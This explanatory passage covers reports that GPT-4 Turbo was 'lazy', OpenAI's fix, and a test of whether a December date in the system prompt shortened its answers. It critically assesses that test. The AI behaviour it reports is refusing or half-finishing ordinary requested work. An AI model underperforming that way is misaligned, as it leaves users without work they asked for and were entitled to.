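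OpenAI released a revised GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024, announced in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), that it intended to reduce this behaviour. In February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model should now be "much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*

One popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. Across 477 answers for each date, the average length was 4,298 with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (Willison, 2023).

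But the difference is only about 5%. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, the reported significance would imply that a December answer is still longer than a May answer about 41% of the time. It's hard to see how such a small difference could explain refusals or half-finished work. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven.

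Still, Lynch's method was better than comparing impressions from different months, because the model and task stayed the same and only the date changed. If the effect was real, an agent whose harness inserts today's date could behave differently in December without a model update or memory of earlier work.
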